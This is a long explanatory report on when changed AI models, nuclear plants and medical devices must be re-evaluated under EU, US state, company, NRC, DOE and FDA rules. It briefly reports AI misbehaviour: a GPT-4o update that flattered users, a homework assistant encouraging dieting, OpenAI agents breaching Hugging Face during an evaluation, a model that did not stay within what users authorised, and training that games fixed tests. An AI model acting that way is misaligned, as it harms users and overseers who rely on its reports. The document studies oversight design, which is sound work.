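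A company could instead treat every round of retraining as a trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, comes close to this. Its imaginary developer runs short evaluations whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or reaches new teams. The post-training condition would trigger an evaluation of the homework assistant's update, and would have triggered one for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But the short evaluations would catch the two faults only if they covered dieting and flattery. METR based the template mainly on the EU's code of practice and does not present it as sufficient to make risks acceptable.

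### Lighter tests and full reassessments in the EU code

The European Commission's code for the most advanced general-purpose models has two levels of re-evaluation. Under Measure 1.1, companies that sign the code must describe and justify the points at which they will run extra "lighter-touch" evaluations. Measure 1.2 suggests defining these points by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and affordances are what its setting allows it to do, such as use tools.

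The company can automate the lighter evaluations, which do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 for scientific rigour, staff qualifications and the use of outside evaluators. If the lighter evaluations, monitoring after release or serious incidents point to a problem, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. The results of a lighter evaluation can therefore determine whether a full one takes place, and if the lighter evaluation has no questions about dieting, it gives the company no reason to look further.

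The full process is compulsory before a model first goes on the market. After that, the main condition is in Measure 7.6, which concerns the Model Report, a document in which the company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

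- One of the conditions that the company itself said would invalidate its justification has occurred.
- "The model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially", for example through further post-training or new tools.
- The way people use the model, or the systems it forms part of, have changed materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
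- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second example covers more than most rules do because it includes propensities, or how a model tends to behave. An update that makes a model much more flattering changes its propensities even if it adds no new capabilities. But the company needs grounds to believe that the change is material. A bad result on a flattery test would provide them, but a company that doesn't measure flattery might have only the unease of a few testers to go on. The harm must also count as a systemic risk, which would probably exclude dieting advice from a small homework service.

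The deadline for a new assessment depends on what triggered it. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update to the report, the update and the full assessment "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". The company conducts this review itself and does not need the AI Office to agree to the change first. The Office receives the updated report within five business days of the company's internal approval. After other triggers, such as an incident, the company should finish within "a reasonable amount of time", and the model can stay available in the meantime if the company still judges the risks acceptable.

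A full assessment starts by identifying risks again, so it can cover hazards that the previous one left out. However, the company may reuse any earlier work it still considers appropriate, which could include the old list of risks. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. If a model received five major updates a year and each required new evaluations of that length, they would take 100 business days. Reusing results and running tests in parallel would reduce this, but the time required is one reason a company might prefer to classify an update as immaterial.

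The code also has a time-based trigger. For its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

Incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. If a model's involvement led to a death, the company must report it within 10 days of learning of that involvement, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports could alert the regulator to an unevaluated hazard even if the company never listed it. But they depend on someone recognising the model's part in the harm, which is harder when a chatbot has encouraged a user over several months.

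### Relief for models that resemble an earlier one

The code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which this risk could lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
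3. There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

If the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, weaker version of a model that evaluators have already examined closely.

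The relief is less suitable for an update that changes a model's behaviour. The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, so a model that has become more flattering may score the same. The third condition mentions propensities but covers only known differences, and a company that has never measured flattery may not know that it has changed. The code calls for companies to leave a wide safety margin for missing information but does not specify how wide.

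The reference model may not have gone through the full process either. A model that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new model with one whose evaluations had gaps, and leave the same gaps in the new model's evaluation.

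The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission began enforcing them, with the power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that does not sign the code must show that it meets these duties in another way.

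### The compute threshold for modified models

The Commission uses training compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \frac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

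Most fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and another company fine-tunes it on 10 million, the fine-tuning uses less than a millionth of the original compute, assuming each token takes about the same amount of calculation. The company would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that fine-tuning on a small set of insecure code can change how a model answers unrelated questions, so compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

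The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It also treats the figure as a guide. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, calls it an "indicative criterion" and notes that other factors could make a change significant enough. Orrick adds that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together. For example, four changes that each use 10% of the original compute would exceed the threshold only if they were added together.

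A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold does not apply to the original developer. In the July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Commission treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life. A developer could therefore retrain its model repeatedly without legally creating a new one, but it must assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's life. For an update like the one to GPT-4o, only the code's test of material change could therefore trigger a new evaluation.

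### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

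*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains when a change counts as substantial under the Act. The change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count as substantial. This rule resembles the change plans that medical regulators approve.

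The breadth of the first assessment therefore affects how often a provider has to repeat it. Schnurr describes a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer adds video analysis and starts assessing existing staff for promotion, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, which might slightly shift its accuracy for different groups, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Whether these changes are substantial depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated.

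In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery. Two other systems use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide when to alert staff about a patient's condition. The first system's vendor updates it under a change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The distribution of scores now differs from the one the other vendors tested with, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hazard comes from how the three systems work together, and none of them has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

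Ferrario and Hatherley argue that even for a single system, retraining or a shift in accuracy for one group can stay within the limits of the original assessment and still change how far users should rely on the results. Under an EU guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This saves work if the company knows which aspects are unaffected, but the company may wrongly treat a hazard it has not evaluated as one of them.

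The rule fits general-purpose chatbots less well because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline for judging changes. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr considers the legal position unclear if the company's recruiters only use the chatbot to summarise CVs.

It is also unclear when a live trial counts as release. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that developers routinely send some users' requests to an updated model in A/B tests. If regulators counted all such trials as release, they would slow down a useful way of finding faults, but if they counted none, a developer could expose many people to a new version before finishing its assessment.

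No provider has to follow the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the AI Act, postponed them to allow time for technical standards and other support (Mayer Brown, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices.

### Publication duties in US states

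California's SB 53 also has a trigger based on modification, but it requires the developer to publish a report. The developer must publish this transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. For large developers, the report must include a summary of catastrophic risk assessments. The developer can therefore release the change and the report together, without waiting for anyone to read the report.

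The law requires large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it gives no numerical test for a substantial modification. If a company defined the term only by scores on weapons and cyberattack tests, it would not need to publish a new report under that definition just because its model had become more flattering to users.

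SB 53 can still indirectly require a large developer to delay a release. If the developer promises in its own framework to finish certain evaluations before release, the state can enforce that promise.

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced this prohibition with requirements for published frameworks and reports. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

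### Triggers in company policies

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, and major changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights, that mean earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would probably have met none of these conditions, since it was an incremental change in personality.

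Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company assesses risk before a new frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Anthropic has moved towards assessing risk on a schedule. Its May 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. A regular report can cover changes that a capability trigger would miss, but only if its authors look for them. Users may also have had the changed system for months before the report is published.

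These policies focus on capability because they aim to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An increase in capability is a reasonable warning sign for those harms, but a much weaker one for flattery or encouragement of dieting, which can worsen while capability stays the same.

### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training and started rewriting its safety framework.

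On 28 September, the company proposed preparing safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The proposal would move one point of review from release to training, which makes sense if a model can cause harm during training or testing. Reviewers could spot and challenge the omission of an important hazard more easily in a safety case than in a list of test scores, but they could still miss it.

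OpenAI also held back a model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company was able to do this because staff had tested whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and found that it did not do so reliably. OpenAI had published no threshold for this fault, so the decision is some evidence that it will stop a release over behaviour outside its three tracked categories.

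### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" are too vague, because regulators rarely connect them to measurable behaviour. They propose three triggers with different consequences:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
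| Drift | A shift beyond a set limit in the model's answers to a large, fixed group of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools, routing or similar parts | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have required xAI to disclose the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt, although possibly only after users had seen the results. It would not apply to the homework assistant, because the company retrained the model without changing the parts around it. The capability trigger would probably not apply either.

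The drift trigger is the most likely to detect the homework assistant's update. A more encouraging model would probably answer many ordinary questions differently, and the trigger works even if no one has identified the harm. But it requires only new documentation, so the company could record that the assistant had become warmer and continue to offer it. A full review of every large drift would be more protective, but it would delay harmless changes in style.

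Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could optimise for the tests. A company that knows the fixed prompts can train the model to keep its answers to them stable while other answers change. It might also do this by accident, by choosing the candidate update that sets off the fewest triggers. As with the models trained on wrong maths answers, a model can do well on a fixed set of questions while its other behaviour gets worse.

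A company could also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a drift of more than 5 points triggers a new evaluation, and three successive updates each move the score 3 points in the same direction. If the company compares each version with the one before, no update exceeds the limit, despite a total change of 9 points. If it compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated, the second update triggers a new evaluation because the score has moved 6 points.

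To make it harder to optimise for the tests, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing them regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to questions hidden from developers. They expect this to reduce the problem without removing it. They leave open which behaviours the tests should measure and where the limits should be, and their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The proposal best suits models that a company hosts itself, because once a developer releases a model's weights, others can change the model without telling the developer.

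## The nuclear rule on changes outside the safety analysis

Operators of US nuclear power plants replace valves, rewrite procedures and install new equipment throughout a plant's working life. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation, they may make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless it meets one of eight criteria. Two of the criteria concern accidents and equipment failures that the plant's safety analysis did not cover, so some changes that could introduce unevaluated hazards need NRC approval.

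### From a proposed change to a licence amendment

The baseline is the final safety analysis report, which the operator submits to obtain its licence and later updates. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents the operator analysed and the methods it used. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out the process:

1. The operator screens the proposal to see whether it counts as a change. It does if it adds, removes or modifies something in a way that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work.
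2. The operator checks the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Altering them always requires a licence amendment.
3. The operator compares the change with the eight criteria.
4. If the change meets none of them, the operator records its reasons in a written evaluation and may go ahead. If the change meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment first.
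5. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of the changes it has made and a summary of each evaluation.

Tests and experiments that the safety analysis report does not describe go through the same comparison. The operator must keep its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

Screening removes trivial changes, such as new job titles, but the operator cannot ignore a change to a component just because the report does not mention that component. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the current version of the rule, gives the example of a pump's bearings. The report may describe only the pump, but new bearings could affect how well the pump works, so the operator must check whether they do.

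An operator can act as soon as it finishes its own evaluation, but an amendment is much slower because it needs the NRC's review and may face a legal challenge. Under hearing rules published in November 2026, contested amendments generally follow a 12-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. While it waits, the operator can sometimes install and test new equipment if those steps do not themselves need approval. If the NRC then refuses the amendment, the operator has to modify the equipment or leave it unused.

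### Two changes compared with the criteria

The table applies the criteria to two changes based on brief examples in the NRC's 1999 notice. The details and most of the answers are illustrative.

In one case, the operator replaces a motor-driven valve with an air-driven valve of the same quality. The new valve could stick shut if its air supply fails, but the safety analysis already covers the valve sticking shut. In the other, a plant has two separate emergency cooling systems, either of which would be enough in an accident. The operator wants to join them with a pipe but does not plan to install valves that would reliably isolate one system from the other.

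| Would the change do this? | New valve | Connecting pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Make an evaluated accident more than minimally more frequent | No | No |
| Make an evaluated malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely | No | Yes |
| Increase the radiation dose from an evaluated accident more than minimally | No | Possibly |
| Increase the radiation dose from an evaluated malfunction more than minimally | No | Possibly |
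| Create the possibility of an accident of a different type | No | No |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | No | Yes |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | No | Possibly |
| Depart from an analysis method described in the report | No | No |

The operator can install the valve after writing its evaluation. The pipe needs a licence amendment because a single leak could now drain both cooling systems, whereas the safety analysis assumed that one fault would disable only one. One "yes" is enough to require an amendment, so the operator does not need to resolve the three uncertain answers.

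The NRC might still approve the pipe after seeing a better design or additional analysis, since the need for an amendment does not establish that a change is dangerous.

### Accidents of a different type and malfunctions with a different result

The first four criteria in the table allow a minimal increase, but the criteria for new types of accident and new malfunction results do not. If a change would create the possibility of a new type of accident, the operator needs approval even if it considers the accident very unlikely.

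The accident must still be credible. In its 1999 notice, the NRC defined credible accidents as those that could arise under the assumptions of the original analysis, such as a single random equipment failure or the loss of outside power. An accident that requires several independent failures does not count. A new cause of an accident the operator has already analysed does not count either, but the change may need approval if the new cause makes that accident more frequent.

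Commenters suggested three signs of a different type of accident, and the NRC agreed they were useful. The signs were a new or larger route by which radioactive material might escape, a new way a protective barrier might fail, and a new sequence of events that could seriously damage the metal cladding around the fuel.

For malfunctions, the effect matters more than the cause. The earlier version of the rule covered malfunctions "of a different type". This could have included the failure of an air-driven valve that replaced a motor-driven one, since a motor-driven valve cannot fail through loss of air. The 1999 version covers malfunctions "with a different result", so the operator looks at what happens to the plant when the valve sticks. Engineers work this out with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a part can fail and the consequences of each. Some changes require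 a new analysis before the operator can compare the results.

One commenter wanted the same approach for accidents, so that a new accident with a familiar outcome would not need approval. The NRC refused because it thought this would conflict with a separate rule, under which the possibility of a new type of accident helps determine whether an amendment raises a significant hazard. The current text is therefore stricter about new accidents than about new ways for equipment to fail.

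Both criteria depend on the imagination of the operator's engineers, who cannot report that a change creates a new accident if they have not thought of that accident. The written evaluation reduces this weakness somewhat, because an inspector can later read the reasoning and notice an omission, but the change may already be in service by then.

The wording also leaves a gap for hazards that already exist but are missing from the report. Suppose a room full of electrical equipment could always have flooded in a way nobody analysed, and a new pipe makes the flood ten times more likely. The frequency criterion covers only accidents already evaluated. The criterion for a different type of accident does not clearly apply either, because the flood was already possible. The operator would probably need approval only if the change also affected something in the report, or if the flood had previously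 been too unlikely to count as credible.

In explaining the rule, the NRC assumes that the report already covers any serious and credible accident that was possible before the change. This is reasonable for a plant with a thorough analysis. The assumption fails if the original analysis missed or underestimated something important, as happened with the tsunami risk at Fukushima. It would fit even less well for an AI update that worsens a harm its developer has never tested for.

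### From the unreviewed safety question to the minimal increase

The US government introduced the rule in 1962, so that operators could make some changes without prior approval, and revised its criteria in 1968. Until 1999, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change did so in any of three cases:

- The probability or consequences of an evaluated accident or malfunction "may be increased".
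- The possibility of an accident or malfunction of a different type "may be created".
- The change would reduce the margin of safety defined in the basis for a technical specification.

According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's 2026 proposal to amend the rule again, the revision came about because operators applied these criteria inconsistently. The word "may" caused particular difficulty because an engineer can rarely prove that a change has no chance of making a malfunction slightly more likely. Under a strict reading, operators therefore had to send many small changes to the regulator. The NRC concluded in 1999 that this significantly burdened the industry without a clear benefit to safety.

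It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused the need for a review with a judgement that a change was unsafe.

The NRC based its case for allowing minimal increases on how it had licensed the plants. Reviewers had sorted accidents into rough frequency classes, such as those likely to occur once in a plant's life. They had usually assumed that equipment would fail and checked whether the plant could withstand it, without estimating how often such failures would occur. An increase too small to affect those judgements would not have changed the decision to license the plant. The NRC also set its dose limits conservatively, which left room for small increases.

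Sixty organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Forty endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group that broadly supported the NRC's intentions but wanted to change particular provisions. A few respondents thought the revision was unnecessary and wanted the NRC to endorse the institute's existing guidelines instead. Others found the word "minimal" too vague and wanted numerical limits.

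The NRC kept the test for accident frequency largely qualitative. An increase can be more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. An increase that moves an accident into a more frequent class is always more than minimal, but an increase within a class can also be more than minimal because the classes are wide.

For radiation doses, the NRC did set numbers. Most commenters preferred a limit based on the remaining distance to the regulatory maximum, though some suggested allowing operators to go all the way to the maximum before seeking approval. The NRC rejected that as inconsistent with a minimal increase. With $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ as the calculated doses before and after a change, it adopted this test:

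$$D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} \leq 0.1 \times (L - D_{\text{old}}) \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{new}} \leq G$$

Here $L$ is the regulatory limit and $G$ is a lower guideline value that the NRC has set for some types of accident. The notice works through these examples, with doses in rem, a unit of radiation dose:

| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Limit | Largest allowed increase | Approval needed? |
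|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident, plant A | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | No |
| Fuel handling accident, plant B | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, dose in the control room | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

Plant B needs approval even though its dose after the change is lower than plant A's. Both doses are below the 75 rem guideline for this accident, but plant B's increase of 40 rem is too large. The increase in the control room example is much smaller, but the dose was already close to the limit.

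The operator compares each change with the plant as it now stands, including earlier changes, so a series of small changes could in theory use up much of the margin. Suppose an accident has a limit of 300 rem, no separate guideline and a starting dose of 25 rem. The operator could raise the dose to 52.5 rem in one change and to about 77 rem in the next. After seven such changes, the dose would be about 168 rem and the remaining margin would have fallen from 275 rem to 132, without any single change exceeding the allowance. The permitted step shrinks each time, so the dose never reaches the limit this way. A fixed baseline, as in the example of three small AI updates in the previous section, would trigger a review much sooner.

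The NRC also worried about operators combining changes. If one part of a project increased a risk and another reduced it, a single evaluation might show no net increase, and the harmful part would go unreviewed. Commenters replied that some changes only make sense together, such as a new pump and the procedure it requires. The NRC accepted much of this argument and left the details to guidance.

The old criterion on margins of safety had caused disputes for years because the rule did not define the term. Many commenters wanted to delete the criterion, but the NRC replaced it with the criteria on barrier limits and analysis methods. Without control over methods, an operator could adopt a more favourable calculation, update its report and then show that a later change to the plant stays within the new figures.

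### The steam generators at San Onofre

The rule came under scrutiny after a failure at San Onofre, a plant in southern California. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in the plant's two working reactors with new ones made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. A steam generator passes hot water from the reactor through thousands of thin tubes to turn a separate supply of water into steam. The new generators had more tubes, made of a different alloy and held by different supports. Edison obtained amendments to some technical specifications but concluded under 50.59 that the new design did not need full approval in advance.

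On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the Unit 3 generators leaked after less than a year of operation. Edison shut the reactor down. Inspections found that tubes had vibrated and worn against one another, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. Neither reactor restarted, and Edison retired both in June 2013.

An NRC inspection team reported in 2012 that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast the steam would flow around the tubes. The design therefore gave too little protection against vibration. Edison's evaluation relied on the same design work and did not identify the risk of tube-to-tube wear.

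The criteria could have required approval if Edison had predicted the wear. Safety analyses already covered the rupture of a steam generator tube, so the most relevant questions were whether the new design would make a rupture more frequent or a tube failure more likely. Several tubes failing together might also have counted as a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed. But an engineer relying on a model that predicted stable tubes could answer "no" to all these questions in good faith.

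The inspection team found that Edison had not adequately addressed whether using different structural analysis software departed from the methods in its safety analysis report. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation, and that there was no assurance that the agency had been right to accept the replacement without a full amendment.

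These findings suggest that the problem lay more in the design and in how Edison and the NRC applied the rule than in the wording of the criteria. But the rule itself also has a limit, because the operator uses its own and its suppliers' predictions to decide whether a change needs review. An error in those predictions can lead the operator to skip the review that might have caught it. A full amendment review would have given outside experts a chance to question the steam-flow model, though they might also have missed the error.

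### The Energy Department's duty to act on a faulty analysis

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories and weapons sites that the NRC mostly does not regulate. Its rule for changes at these facilities, 10 CFR 830.203, still uses the term "unreviewed safety question". The contractor that runs a facility must follow a department-approved process when it changes equipment or procedures, or runs tests that the existing analysis does not cover. If a change or test involves an unreviewed safety question, the contractor needs the department's approval before proceeding.

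The rule also applies when nobody proposes a change. If a contractor discovers that the existing safety analysis may be inadequate, it must do four things:

1. Put or keep the facility in a safe condition until it has evaluated the situation.
2. Notify the department.
3. Determine whether the situation involves an unreviewed safety question, and promptly report the result.
4. Submit its safety evaluation to the department before lifting any operating restrictions that it imposed for safety.

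Suppose the staff of a storage building find that some containers hold a flammable liquid that the safety analysis assumed was absent. The containers have been there for years, so there is no new change to review. The contractor might stop moving them and ban hot work nearby, such as welding, while engineers assess the fire risk. It could not lift those restrictions just because the work had fallen behind schedule.

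The department's rule therefore covers part of the gap in 50.59, since an existing hazard can trigger action even if no change created it. The NRC deals with such discoveries mostly through other requirements. For example, when inspectors find that a plant differs from its safety analysis report, they may treat the difference as a change the operator made without an evaluation. The operator must then correct the plant or justify its present condition, and may need an amendment to close the matter.

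The duties under the Energy Department's rule still depend on someone finding the problem, so a contractor that never checks the containers has no new information to report. The rule is clearer about what happens after a discovery than about how to search for problems.

### The changes proposed in July 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed two changes to 50.59 as part of a package of more than 550 pages. President Trump had ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025. The NRC estimates that the full package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, but that figure includes savings from many unrelated changes, such as longer licences.

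One change would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an accident or malfunction is at most minimally more likely. Some commenters asked for this in 1998, when the NRC consulted on its earlier revision of the rule. The NRC declined in 1999 because 50.59 was built around a defined set of accidents, while the available guidance on risk estimates also included more severe ones. It now considers the methods mature enough for this use.

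The estimates would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and other events could combine to cause an accident. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. In simplified form:

$$\text{Core damage frequency} = \sum_i f_i \, p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how often event $i$ occurs each year and $p_i$ is the chance that it leads to core damage. If a loss of outside power occurs 0.02 times a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, it adds 0.000002 to the total. Operators would also calculate the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material.

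The risk total excludes any event missing from the model, both before and after a change, so a reassuring figure is evidence only about the events the model includes. The proposal limits this problem by keeping the other criteria. An operator with excellent risk figures would still need approval for a change that could create a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The risk model would need to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The NRC argues that such models can also reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses.

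The second change would relax the criterion on analysis methods. An operator generally needs approval to switch to a method the NRC has not approved for that use. The NRC argues that this discourages operators from adopting more accurate computer models. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve a programme for testing the models, and the operator could then adopt new methods within that programme without a separate review. The programme would have to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, test its predictions against real data and measure the uncertainty in its results.

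At San Onofre, better validation might have exposed the error in the steam-flow model, but only if the tests had included conditions like those in the new generators. The model could have passed tests against older, smaller designs and been approved with the error still in it. The NRC says it would require a process tailored to each method, because no single test programme would suit them all.

A separate part of the package could affect which accidents the safety analysis includes. It would define "design basis events" and rarer "beyond design basis events", with numerical thresholds separating the two. The NRC acknowledges that this could remove some events from consideration if an operator finds them not credible and no regulation specifically covers them. The wording of the criterion on different types of accident would not change, but operators might compare changes with a shorter list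 of accidents.

The NRC does not appear to have finalised the two changes by late November 2026. Public comment closed on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule as planned for 26 February 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC finalised a different rule in October, on reusing government test data in reactor applications, and that the agency called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's order.

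The agency may also have fewer experienced people to review the changes that still need approval. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost some of its most senior staff, and that the White House's budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Letting operators decide more cases would reduce the agency's workload, but the NRC would still need experts to inspect their evaluations and challenge weak ones.

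## Medical devices: approving a range of future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers make the first decision about most changes to their devices. Unlike the NRC under 50.59, it can approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device.

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The FDA clears the device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires more evidence. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024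 came through the 510(k) route. Their median review took 151 days.

### When a changed device needs a new submission

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or alters its intended use in a major way. It may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. For other changes, the manufacturer keeps a record that FDA investigators can demand to see.

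FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the rule. If the manufacturer intends the change to have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness, it will probably need a new 510(k), even if the effect is an improvement. Otherwise, it works through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and can go ahead.
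2. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, documentation is usually enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not effectively control? Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If either answer is yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k). If not, the manufacturer documents its reasons.

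In one example from the guidance, a company adds a new measure of brain activity to a monitor. An error in the calculation could lead a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis, and the cleared monitor has no safeguard against it, so the company needs a new 510(k). In another example, software turns off a motor before it gets hot enough to cause a minor burn. The cleared device did not control this hazard either, but the harm is not serious, so the company does not need a new 510(k) under the third question.

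If a manufacturer's assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) even if every test goes well. If the assessment finds no such possibility but a later test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer should repeat the assessment. Under a similar policy at OpenAI, the testers' unease about the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have been a reason to reassess it.

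The FDA also notes that software failures tend to be systematic, so the usual statistical methods cannot give their probability. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. This prevents the manufacturer from dismissing a serious hazard just because its probability is unknown.

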